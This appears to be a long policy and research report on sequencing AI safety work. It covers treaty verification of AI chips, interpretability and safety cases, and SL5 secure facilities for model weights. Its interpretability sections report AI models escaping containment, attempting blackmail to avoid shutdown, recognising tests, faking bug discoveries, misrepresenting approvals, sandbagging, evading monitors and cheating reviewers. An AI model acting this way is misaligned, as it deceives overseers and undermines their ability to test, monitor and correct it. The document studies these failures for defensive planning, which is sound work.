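| Mutually verified data centre | Idea | A few years, as part of a full scheme (Harack and colleagues) | Work that nobody sends for checking |

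Harack and colleagues say that the difficulty, cost and time of installing network devices at scale remain open questions, so "several months" is best read as the fastest plausible case. Astral Codex Ten gives a longer estimate of one to two years for Plan A's monitoring technology, but its author has recommended grants to organizations developing that technology and may be inclined to think it will work.

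### Treaties that did not wait

Nuclear and biological arms control offer some evidence of what governments do when they cannot yet check compliance with a rule. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned the nuclear tests they could already check, those in the atmosphere, in space and under water, instead of waiting for better technology. They left out underground tests, which were harder to detect from abroad, because they could not agree on on-site inspections.

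In 1974 the Americans and Soviets agreed to limit the size of underground tests as well. This required them to measure explosions, not just detect them. The treaty entered into force only in 1990, after they had negotiated a new verification protocol. The sixteen-year delay is discouraging, but verification was not its only cause, because relations between the two governments also worsened badly. The treaty still had some use before 1990, since both governments had said they would observe the limit. Baker finds no clear violation of any of the test-ban treaties.

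The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows the risk of going ahead without any verification. Governments concluded it quickly, but it did not stop the Soviet Union, which had signed it, from secretly expanding its biological weapons programme.

In Baker's review, the strongest verification system for each main type of nuclear treaty has had no known major failure, though weaker, earlier systems did fail. International nuclear inspectors at first concentrated on the facilities that states had declared and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections, which drove governments to strengthen the system. An AI agreement that monitored declared chips well but neglected to search for undeclared ones would repeat the inspectors' early mistake.

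Baker concludes that two things must be ready in advance. One is an affordable, attack-resistant way to check AI hardware without revealing secrets. The other is an incomplete verification system that already has legal authority and precedents, so that governments can quickly close its gaps when they find the political will. He observes that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. The Americans and Soviets, for example, inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before they accepted inspections of long-range ones, where the stakes were higher.

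Good verification has to wait for a limited agreement, among other things, which partly reverses the order of the two steps. The agreement gives inspectors the right to enter and gives both governments practice in dealing with them. Baker's case for the hardware depends on monitoring functions built into chips. More recent designs put most of the devices outside the chips, which may shorten the hardware preparation but does not give inspectors the legal authority to enter.

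Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, using data from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. In treaties between two states, the states inspected each other in 95 per cent of cases. In treaties among many states, an international institution provided the inspectors in 47.4 per cent of cases. Institutions were eight to nine times as likely to use remote monitoring, such as always-on cameras.

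The United States and China could probably start with their own inspectors and create a new international organisation later, which would remove a step from the critical path. A good precedent is the 1987 treaty under which about thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. The researchers recommend a new organisation, but for a treaty with many members. They also suggest that unusual computing activity should trigger inspections automatically, because governments have tended not to demand an inspection when the suspected country has a powerful protector.

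Their findings describe how states inspect but cannot show how often states sign without a means of inspection, because the data cover only mechanisms in treaties. The researchers also question how far the comparison with AI holds. The nerve agent sarin has no peaceful use, for instance, but the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Chemical inspection rules from 1997 still largely work, while AI changes so fast that inspectors might have to revise the rules for it every six to 24 months.

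### Starting with the means at hand

Several proposals would begin without new verification devices. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, sets its limits in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, require officials to approve and monitor runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, and allow smaller runs without permission. The upper limit is about a quarter of what it took to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025.

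The researchers who drafted the treaty believe it would be technically sufficient to hold off superintelligence if governments implemented it today, though they accept that the political will doesn't exist. A year earlier, Scher and Thiergart had written that the vast majority of verification methods needed years of research. Both claims can be true because inspectors enforcing the draft treaty's near-total ban would only need to establish that no large training run is taking place. If governments allowed some large runs and forbade others, as Plan A does, inspectors would have the harder task of finding out what each run was for. The test-ban treaties differed in a similar way, because detecting a forbidden explosion was easier than measuring one.

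The draft treaty could still miss a small hidden stock of chips. For illustration, 1,000 such chips, each performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and busy half the time, would reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about 23 days. That would only reproduce the kind of model that already existed in 2025, but a state could keep the chips running for a year. Better algorithms would also make a model of any given size more capable, so the treaty restricts research too. Officials would have to enforce those restrictions largely through interviews and whistleblowers, since counting chips would not help.

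Choussat and Khoja (2026), researchers at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, rely even more on people in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*. They propose that the United States and China place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could move around the sites, question staff, and read messages, code and records of computer use. Companies already log most of this for their own purposes, so Choussat and Khoja think inspectors could enforce quite detailed rules, including limits on AIs that do AI research by themselves.

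The proposal's response to the worry about secrets is that they already leak, because staff change jobs, companies post breakthroughs on internal message boards, and spies can bribe or hack their way in. This may be true of companies today, but the argument is weaker for a plan that also includes secure sites, which are meant to stop the leaks. A government that spent years shutting out Chinese spies would then have to admit Chinese inspectors. The proposal could also miss work outside the companies, especially in armies and intelligence agencies. It relies on audits of chip suppliers to look for hidden projects, so it too depends on the stocktake of chips.

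In October 2026, three professors at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed in the Indian newspaper Mint that governments should halt the production of chips that can train frontier models. Factories would make only chips for inference, some of them with an approved model built permanently into the circuits. Enforcement would be easier because chip production depends on so few companies. Only one firm, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it depends on mirrors from a single German firm. The professors believe the pause could last a decade or more.

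This proposal would at first do nothing about existing training chips, which it would phase out once the new chips were available. It acknowledges that countries might not keep up the pause without a thorough census of existing stocks. It argues that a cheater would need hundreds of thousands of chips, for months or years, to get well beyond current frontier models. But that number will fall as algorithms improve. The proposal also adds the step of developing inference-only chips, which Scher and Thiergart list among the things that developers must start on early. MIRI warns that a determined state might still train models on chips that are merely specialised for inference. Governments would have to wait for new chips instead of monitoring devices, although they could close down the old production lines in the meantime.

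### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

So far, the US and Chinese governments have agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. They announced the dialogue after a summit in September 2026, and the White House wanted it to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which give the dialogue different names. The White House calls its subject "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and the Chinese government calls it AI.

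US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for pre-release testing of advanced models before their next summit, in Shenzhen in November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). It is unclear what will count as an incident or who will answer the calls. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that Trump and Xi's summit produced a promise of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. Trump opposed global AI rules on the same trip, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

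Afterwards Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Harack and colleagues see the poorest prospects for verification in military uses. The presidents made this promise although neither can check whether the other keeps it, so the promise resembles the Biological Weapons Convention more than the test bans.

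Other policies may make a stocktake of chips harder to arrange. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips on 16 November, and that China objected. Scher and Thiergart point out that export controls also have an advantage for verification, because fewer governments have to cooperate if fewer countries have AI chips. But China's cooperation matters most. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

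If he is right, a lack of political will is delaying the agreement at least as much as a lack of technology. The technology is still urgent, because political will might appear suddenly after a disaster, and the devices would then take just as long to develop. The dialogue could also be useful before then, because testing a network tap together is a much smaller commitment than limiting AI and would give engineers on both sides the practice that Baker recommends.

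### How long the chain takes

Published estimates range from almost no time to about five years, largely because they cover different kinds of verification. Inspectors could start counting chips as soon as governments let them into the facilities. Monitoring devices might take from several months to two years to develop. A full system that checks detailed rules while protecting secrets would probably take a few years, and Harack and colleagues are confident of it only after five. One to five years is therefore a reasonable range for an agreement like Plan A's.

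The lead time for verification technology runs only from the start of a serious effort. Amodo and Lucid are working on the technology, but their projects are small compared with what a treaty would need. In 2026 IFP, a think tank in Washington, was still recommending that the US government's main AI agency and the industry set up a verification consortium to coordinate the building of a fully verifiable data centre.

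The slowest step is probably the mutually verified data centre and the joint testing it requires. New functions inside chips could take as long, but governments can do without them. More money would help engineers finish the taps sooner, but it would do less to persuade two hostile governments to rely on the same data centre, and neither can complete that work alone.

An international agreement can come before verification technology unless governments insist on detailed rules and also refuse to let the other side's inspectors see the work. Governments could sign a ban on large training runs now and enforce it with inspectors and a count of chips, if they accepted that this would expose some secrets and might miss a small hidden project.

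## Interpretability before safety cases that rest on alignment

A developer that wants to show its model is aligned has fewer substitutes for missing technology than governments that lack verification devices, which can send inspectors instead. The developer can watch how the model behaves, read its written reasoning, or use interpretability to look inside it. How long a safety case has to wait for interpretability depends on what the case must show and how much of that can be supported by the model's behaviour and written reasoning.

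### What a safety case can argue

Safety cases come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties each safety case to a given context of use, so a case for a model answering questions in a chat window does not cover the same model running a company's servers.

A developer can argue that the model is unable to do the harm in question, that barriers and monitoring would stop it, or that it is not inclined to do it. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer and colleagues add a fourth argument, that credible AI advisers have judged the model safe, but the developer must then make the same kind of case for the advisers.

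Inability is the simplest argument to support, because testers need only show that the model fails at dangerous tasks even when they help it do its best. The argument fails once the model succeeds. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model the company had broadly released by September, places it at the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore has to argue that its safeguards would stop an attack or that the model would not attempt one.

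OpenAI relies mostly on safeguards while it trains and tests new models. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" at this stage, so it isolates the models, cuts training off from the internet and monitors what happens. OpenAI adopted much of this after its agents broke out of a test in July 2026 and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, a configuration mistake briefly gave another model internet access. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, found several new vulnerabilities the following month.

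Better engineering can close such gaps, but containment is also limited because making a model useful means removing some of the barriers. A model that manages somebody's files, for example, needs access to them. OpenAI therefore expects alignment to matter more as a model moves from research to use by its staff and then by the public. A developer could write a convincing safety case for a sealed research model without showing that the model is aligned, but would struggle to do so for a very capable model with wide access.

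### What a passed test proves

The obvious way to show that a model is aligned is to test its behavior, and such tests can also give evidence that it isn't. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on tests of honesty and of whether it asked permission before going beyond its task, according to the Wall Street Journal interview quoted in Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

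Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one, partly because testers cannot anticipate every way a model might fail. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the company's existing tests had not captured. In its assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, Anthropic admitted that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment that severe. Both companies then wrote new tests for the failures they had found.

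New tests don't help if the model recognises them as tests and behaves better than it otherwise would. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) describes an attempt to measure this effect in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the staged scenario, an AI assistant learns from company emails that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but in 71 per cent of them its reasoning stated that the scenario was a test.

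The researchers then suppressed the model's internal representations of 28 words and word fragments, such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation". The model mentioned a test in only 3 per cent of these runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. Anyone who had seen only the first 180 runs would have put the rate of blackmail at zero. The model still declined in the large majority of runs, usually saying that blackmail is wrong, so recognising the test was not the only reason for its good behaviour. Suppressing so many concepts at once may also have affected more than the model's suspicion that it was being tested.

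Passing a behavioural test can be weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose, for illustration, that one candidate model in ten secretly works against its developers, that such a model passes the test 95 per cent of the time because it usually recognises it, and that honest models always pass. After a pass, the chance that the model is hostile falls only from 10 per cent to about 9.5 per cent. If reviewers could also inspect the model's internals with a method that caught nine in ten hostile models, however they behaved in the test, a clean result would lower the chance to about 1 per cent. Nearly all of that improvement depends on the method's 90 per cent detection rate, and nobody knows the corresponding rate for any existing method.

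*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, reports that OpenAI's training guidelines recommend tracking whether models recognise tests and setting thresholds that block further work. However, a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and counting only the suspicions it writes down would miss such cases. For example, when an auditor showed Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results about Anthropic disbanding its interpretability team, the model ignored them and made up research news instead, while its internal state contained representations of "fake", "injection" and "fraud".

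### A skeleton case

In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to examine its models during training and internal use. One of them, Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, will place six people at the company for four months. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the four claims Apollo will assess. They come close to outlining a safety case that rests on alignment. Here "subversion" means working covertly against the developer's intentions.

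| Claim | Evidence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Training did not encourage subversion | Training data and records of what training rewarded | A model may learn lessons that its trainers did not foresee |
| 2. Strong tests do not bring out subversion | Behavioural tests and simulated attacks | The model may recognise the tests |
| 3. The model has not attempted subversion in internal use | Activity logs and monitoring alerts | Monitors may miss attempts, or the model may not yet have had a good opportunity |
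| 4. Developers would detect the reasoning behind subversion | Written reasoning and interpretability | Nobody has shown this for reasoning that the model does not write down |
| *Conclusion: the model is not working against its developers* | Claims 1 to 4 together | Claims 2 and 3 prove little if claim 4 is false |

The second and third claims both amount to nobody having seen a problem, which is reassuring only if somebody would have noticed one. The fourth claim addresses whether somebody would have, so most of the case depends on it, but it has the least support. Interpretability can also help with the second claim by showing whether a model recognised a test without mentioning it.

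Goodfire, an interpretability company and another of the four organisations, will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models during training. Interpretability requires access to the models themselves, so this work has to happen wherever the developer guards its weights.

### Reading the words a model does not write

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set his company the goal that interpretability should reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He compared the eventual tool to an MRI scanner and bet strongly that the field would have one within five to ten years, but he worried that powerful AI might arrive first.

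The July 2026 paper shows how far Anthropic had come by then. A language model processes text in layers, and after each layer its state at every word is a long list of numbers. The paper's method, the Jacobian lens, translates these numbers into words. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in the state at one word would affect the model's final state at that word and at every later one, and averaged the answer over a thousand texts:

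J<sub>ℓ</sub> = E[ ∂h<sub>final,t′</sub> / ∂h<sub>ℓ,t</sub> ], for t′ ≥ t

Here h<sub>ℓ,t</sub> is the state at layer ℓ and word t, and E is the average over texts and positions. Multiplying a state by J<sub>ℓ</sub>, and the result by the model's output weights, produces a ranked list of the words that this state tends to make the model say, now or later. Because of the averaging, the list reflects a general tendency, and the model may say none of these words in a given text. The lens also takes little compute to run, since the researchers calculate the matrix only once for each layer.

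In the blackmail scenario, words such as "leverage" appeared in the lens while the model was still reading the emails. The paper's more systematic tests used two models that other researchers had deliberately given misaligned habits. One had learned to cheat on programming tasks and had become more broadly misaligned. The researchers gave this model 40 ordinary programming requests and counted how often words like "fake", "trick" and "secretly" appeared among the lens's top ten at the start of the answer. The words were frequent in the misaligned versions and nearly absent from a clean version of the same model. They still appeared after safety training, though less often.

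The other model had learned to exploit flaws in the automated scorers used in its training, and to hide this. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens's top 25 even when the model was asked to multiply 17 by 23. They never appeared for a comparison model without the hidden aim, and an older method, the logit lens, found neither word.

In the nine-step network, interpretability is ready when reviewers can find aims that testers have planted, and these results come close to that. But the researchers already knew what kind of aim to expect and counted words that would reveal it. Reviewers of a new model would have to notice a suspicious word among thousands of harmless ones. The cheating model showed no signal in any version when the request had nothing to do with programming, so an auditor who tried only ordinary conversation would have found nothing. An aim planted in a short burst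 of extra training may also leave a plainer trace than one that grows gradually during normal training.

The paper also lists limits of the method. The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single word or fragment in the model's vocabulary, and some of its readings make no sense to a person. Well-practised behaviour seems to bypass the part of the model that the lens reads, so habitual deception might too. The researchers call the lens a useful addition to alignment audits but do not claim that it is sufficient.

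One of their findings could make the lens harder to use as evidence. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. The model then behaved better even when nobody interrupted it, and words like "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens. This may be a good way to improve a model, but a developer that trains a model until the right words appear in its internal state can't treat those words as independent proof that the model is aligned, because the training could have produced the words without making the model aligned.

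### Interpretability in audits and monitoring

Developers already use interpretability on models they release. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the lens helped explain several kinds of misconduct. In one session, the model failed to find a bug in some software, so it decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" when the model made this decision and "fake" as it began to act, before it had written anything that suggested deception. In another case, the model had a second AI approve its action and then passed the approval off as a human's, while "fake" and "fraud" appeared in the lens.

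These examples show that the lens can reveal an intention at the moment when it matters, but they can't be used to estimate how often it misses one, because in each of them the misconduct is also visible in what the model did. To measure the miss rate, auditors would need cases where the model's actions looked innocent and they had another way of knowing that its intention was not.

OpenAI uses a related technique for monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything worrying to automated investigators. The system adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it monitors, which suggests OpenAI considers it worthwhile. But a classifier usually measures only a concept its builders chose in advance, so it can catch familiar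 kinds of misbehaviour but gives less evidence about aims nobody thought to look for. It therefore suits the third claim in the skeleton better than the fourth.

### Written reasoning as a stopgap

Developers can read a model's written reasoning without interpretability, and that reasoning supports the fourth claim quite well as long as it is a fair record of how the model reaches its decisions.

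That support is getting weaker. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without detection and sometimes get past the monitors during sabotage tasks. The company found no sign that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking text, and thinks the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the technical report on Astra, which calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

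OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from tests in which it instructed the model to hide, and that Astra is better aligned than Sol overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. This is encouraging, but if the flags depended partly on the model's written reasoning, some of the improvement could come from Astra writing less down. Flags based on its actions would not have this problem. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit alignment that go beyond written reasoning.

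Changes in model design could weaken the stopgap further. Astra uses looped transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly so that a model can do more work before it writes anything. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Developers would then have to rely on interpretability instead of written reasoning, and they might also need new tools, since the lens's inventors do not know how well their findings apply to other designs.

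### Safety cases before training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI treats that as an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee, which makes it difficult to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

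OpenAI's proposal moves the safety case much earlier in a transition plan. In the nine-step network, the developer needs the case before it decides to build its next system. Under the proposal, it would also need one while building the system, before anyone knows how the finished model will behave. The guidelines cover training the model to prevent misaligned behaviour, containing it and monitoring it, but not its use by staff or the public.

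Three days later, OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning on its most advanced models, which it had paused after the September escape. It cited tighter security and a ban on internet access. By November, it reported that it had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of alignment throughout training. The company appears to have restarted mainly because it trusted its containment more, and it did not wait until it could read its models' aims.

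OpenAI has also proposed making readable reasoning a condition for continuing development. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company wants the criteria for passing its first shared capability threshold to focus on how well developers can monitor a model. The proposal leaves open who would enforce this. If the criteria were enforced, a developer whose models became harder to monitor would have to find another way to read them or stop at the threshold. Interpretability would then move onto the critical path for further development.

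### Managing without interpretability

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued that interpretability should not be expected to prove that a model is honest. Current tools capture only part of what a model computes, and it is very hard to show that something is absent from a system nobody fully understands. He also doubted that behavioural tests would become highly reliable in time. He recommended using interpretability alongside other tools, for example to investigate strange behaviour or to check whether a model recognises a test.

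If Nanda is right, the interpretability step takes less time because it has less to deliver. The safety case would then need a weaker conclusion too, perhaps that hidden hostility is unlikely and that containment would limit the damage. That might be enough for an AI doing alignment research in containment, but not for one running a government.

The UK AI Security Institute's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines a case that would remove interpretability as a predecessor. It concerns an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The developer trains the AI through debate, in which another equally capable AI points out flaws in its answers and a person judges. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than to expose. The argument rests on four claims: the AI has become good at debate, being good at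 debate means being mostly honest, the AI will not become much less honest once in use, and the setting can tolerate some errors.

None of these claims requires anyone to look inside the model. But the institute presents the sketch as a list of open research problems, including how to ensure the AI does not hold back during training. Those problems would replace interpretability as predecessors, and solving them might take just as long. The fourth claim also restricts the case to work where a few lies would do little harm, so an AI that could cause a catastrophe with a single act would need a different argument.

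### Automated alignment research

Another option is to keep interpretability in the plan but have AIs do much of the research. Anthropic asked in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) whether models could help align their successors. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports the most detailed attempt so far.

Researchers set teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to work on ten known failures, including deception, flattery and giving in to malicious requests. The agents read the literature, proposed a training method, and tried it on a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. They then saw their score, shared their results and repeated the process for up to 48 hours. To prevent shortcuts, the researchers kept one test hidden for each failure and rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

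For all ten failures, the agents' leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden test. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers, given up to eight hours each, proposed 30 methods covering seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap between the model's starting score and a perfect one, while the human researchers closed 20 per cent.

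The comparison favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans could not test and revise their ideas, while each agent team's result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which probably scored well by luck. Cost is perhaps a better measure of what the agents offer. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on aligning an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After about 60 hours and with about 2,400 training examples, the early version scored 65 per cent in an automated audit of its behaviour, against 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. So the weaker model did most of the measurable alignment work on the stronger one.

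All these scores measure behaviour in tests. The agents improved the second claim in the skeleton but added nothing to the fourth. In the experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues did reject methods that made the model more aware of being tested, which removes one way to raise scores without improving alignment. They also point out that agents have nothing to optimise when nobody has a test for a failure, as with hidden hostility. They think alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because the hardest failures may appear only in tasks that last for days.

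The researchers also confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in eight of those an agent tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposals. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating. But cheating would be harder to notice in work on hidden aims, which lacks a clear score. Automated research could therefore shorten the wait for interpretability, for example by trying many versions of a tool on models with planted aims, but safety cases that rest on alignment would still have to wait for it.

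### The slowest step

Learning how often an interpretability tool misses aims that nobody planted will probably take longer than building one that finds planted aims, since the Jacobian lens already does something close to the latter. Measuring the miss rate requires models that became misaligned on their own and an independent way of knowing that they did. But when a model hides its aims well, nobody knows to include it in the sample. Researchers could instead plant aims in ways that imitate ordinary training and keep them secret from the auditors, but they would still have to argue that the imitation was good enough.

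Amodei's goal and his bet together put the arrival of a reliable diagnostic tool between 2027 and 2035. He heads a company that invests heavily in the field, and neither the goal nor the bet includes the time needed to measure what the tool misses. No published estimate of that time seems to exist, so a planner should leave it blank instead of using the 2027 goal.

A safety case that rests on alignment has a hard dependency on some way of checking a model's aims that the model can't fool. Without one, the only evidence is that the model passed its tests. The dependency on interpretability itself is soft, because a developer can rely on containment for a sealed model, and debate may one day support a case for research assistants. The model's written reasoning still provides part of the check. If that reasoning keeps becoming less informative and debate remains unproven, interpretability will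 be the only method left, and the dependency on it will become hard.

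## Secure facilities before sensitive research

A safety case means little once someone has stolen the model's weights, so the third chain in the nine-step network leads to a site where developers can do sensitive research and protect it from theft.

### What a developer has to protect

The weights are the most obvious target. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a paper from the American think tank IAPS, notes that they take hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing, data and labour to produce, yet an adversary who steals them can easily use them. They are also terabytes in size, so nobody can memorise them and a thief would struggle to copy them out unnoticed. But a company cannot undo the theft of its weights the way it can change a stolen password, because the thief runs them on his own computers, where the company cannot switch them off. The company may not even notice the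 theft, because it still has its own copy.

Research methods are harder to guard. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that a few lines of code, a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. It recommends dividing knowledge among staff so that few people know a whole method. That works only if the company starts early, because researchers who leave take what they know with them.

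Attackers might tamper with training instead of stealing its results. For example, they could plant data that gives a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret signal triggers. Moving the model to a secure site afterwards would not remove the backdoor.

A secure site has to protect training data from the start of a training run, methods from the day researchers discover them, and weights from the day a model becomes worth stealing. If planners consider only when a model will become dangerous, they will schedule the site to be ready too late.

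### Five levels of security

RAND (2024), an American research institute, identified 38 ways to attack a developer's model weights and defined five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger kind of attacker. SL1 should stop amateurs, and SL2 professional criminals who look for easy targets. SL3 should stop organised cybercrime and dishonest insiders, and SL4 the routine operations of leading state agencies. RAND estimated that an amateur would have less than a 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in the software that runs a model, while the most capable states would have more than an 80 per cent chance.

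Security Level 5 (SL5) is a level of protection that could plausibly defeat the top-priority operations of the world's most capable cyber powers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes such an operation as comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The attackers could also use access their state had built up over decades.

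Thiergart and colleagues of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that began work in March 2025, published a draft standard in March 2026. It deliberately covers only measures that developers must plan years ahead, and it is mainly for AI companies close to fully automating their own research. Security officers from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but the Task Force cautions that they do not necessarily endorse everything in it.

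### An isolated network

Under the draft standard, sensitive research takes place on a network with no connection to the outside world. The network can connect several buildings, even offices in another city, but only over encrypted links. Each link needs two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic.

A developer could disconnect from the internet in an afternoon, but its research would stop. Researchers constantly bring in code and training data from the internet, and on an isolated network all of it has to wait in a separate area while software, and sometimes a person, checks it for hidden attacks. Thiergart and colleagues admit that nobody can yet do these checks reliably against a sophisticated adversary. Disconnecting late also would not remove copies the company has already made elsewhere or an intruder's software already inside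 the network.

### Weight enclaves

The weights stay in weight enclaves, which are separate areas within the isolated network, each in a single building. The enclave's computers run only code that the developer has already tested and signed, and nobody may write or change code interactively there.

The most distinctive protection is a hardware limit on how much data can leave. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's weights take up two terabytes and the limit is one megabit per second. A thief who got past every other defence and controlled the whole channel would still need about 185 days to get the weights out. The same channel could carry roughly 20,000 words a second, so 400 AI researchers in the enclave would fill it if each wrote 50 words a second. The protection works only if the weights are much larger than the output the developer needs, as Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge.

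The limit also affects how a company trains its models. Large training runs sometimes use several data centres at once, which must exchange enormous updates. Staff would have to carry anything above the limit between enclaves on encrypted drives, and Thiergart and colleagues say that training across distant sites may be infeasible. A company that had already spread its chips over several states would have to redesign its training or bring the chips together, because installing a device would not fix the problem.

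### Rooms for secrets

The buildings follow some of the American rules for rooms that hold the most sensitive intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, with no windows unless safety codes require them. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors. Shielding blocks the faint radio signals that computers give off, which a skilled eavesdropper can use to reconstruct data. In the weight enclaves, the racks holding the most sensitive models need their own shielding, which should cut the power of escaping signals by a factor of ten billion.

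Adding a continuous shield around a hall full of running computers is much harder than adding a door later, and the standard calls for builders to include the shielding during construction as far as practicable. Location also matters, because guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if staff leave protected material outside a safe, and a developer cannot easily move a remote data centre closer to its guards.

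The draft's rule for approving a site is weaker than the nine-step network assumes. In the network, an outside authority approves the site, but the draft lets the company's own security chief or site manager do it. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this gives meaningful assurance. A planner who wants outside approval should add time for it, since somebody would first have to set up an authority with the right expertise.

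### Chips

People and ordinary computers inside a guarded building might still compromise its security, so the draft standard also includes protections inside AI chips. A chip should hold its own secret keys, run only signed code and prevent its host computer from reading its memory. It should also encrypt data it sends to other chips and resist physical tampering.

Current chips lack some necessary security features. Thiergart and colleagues point out that memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends partly on a secure area in the computer's main processor, and that manufacturers' security claims exclude physical attacks. Engineers have to include the missing features before they send a chip's design to the factory. That takes years, and a customer who asks after the design is complete has to wait for the next generation. The draft therefore recommends that companies approach chip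 makers at the design stage.

A developer may be able to avoid waiting for a manufacturer to prevent one kind of attack, in which an intruder chains together harmless-looking operations to smuggle data out. It could run only fixed bundles of operations that it has checked for leaks, singly and in combination. This would make the developer's own software more complicated, and would not protect a chip from physical attacks such as drilling.

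### Staff

The draft sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity. Only people cleared for the highest level may enter the secure rooms unescorted, and two of them must be present at all times. Everyone else, including repair technicians, needs a constant escort from that group, so a finished site cannot operate until the company has cleared enough people.

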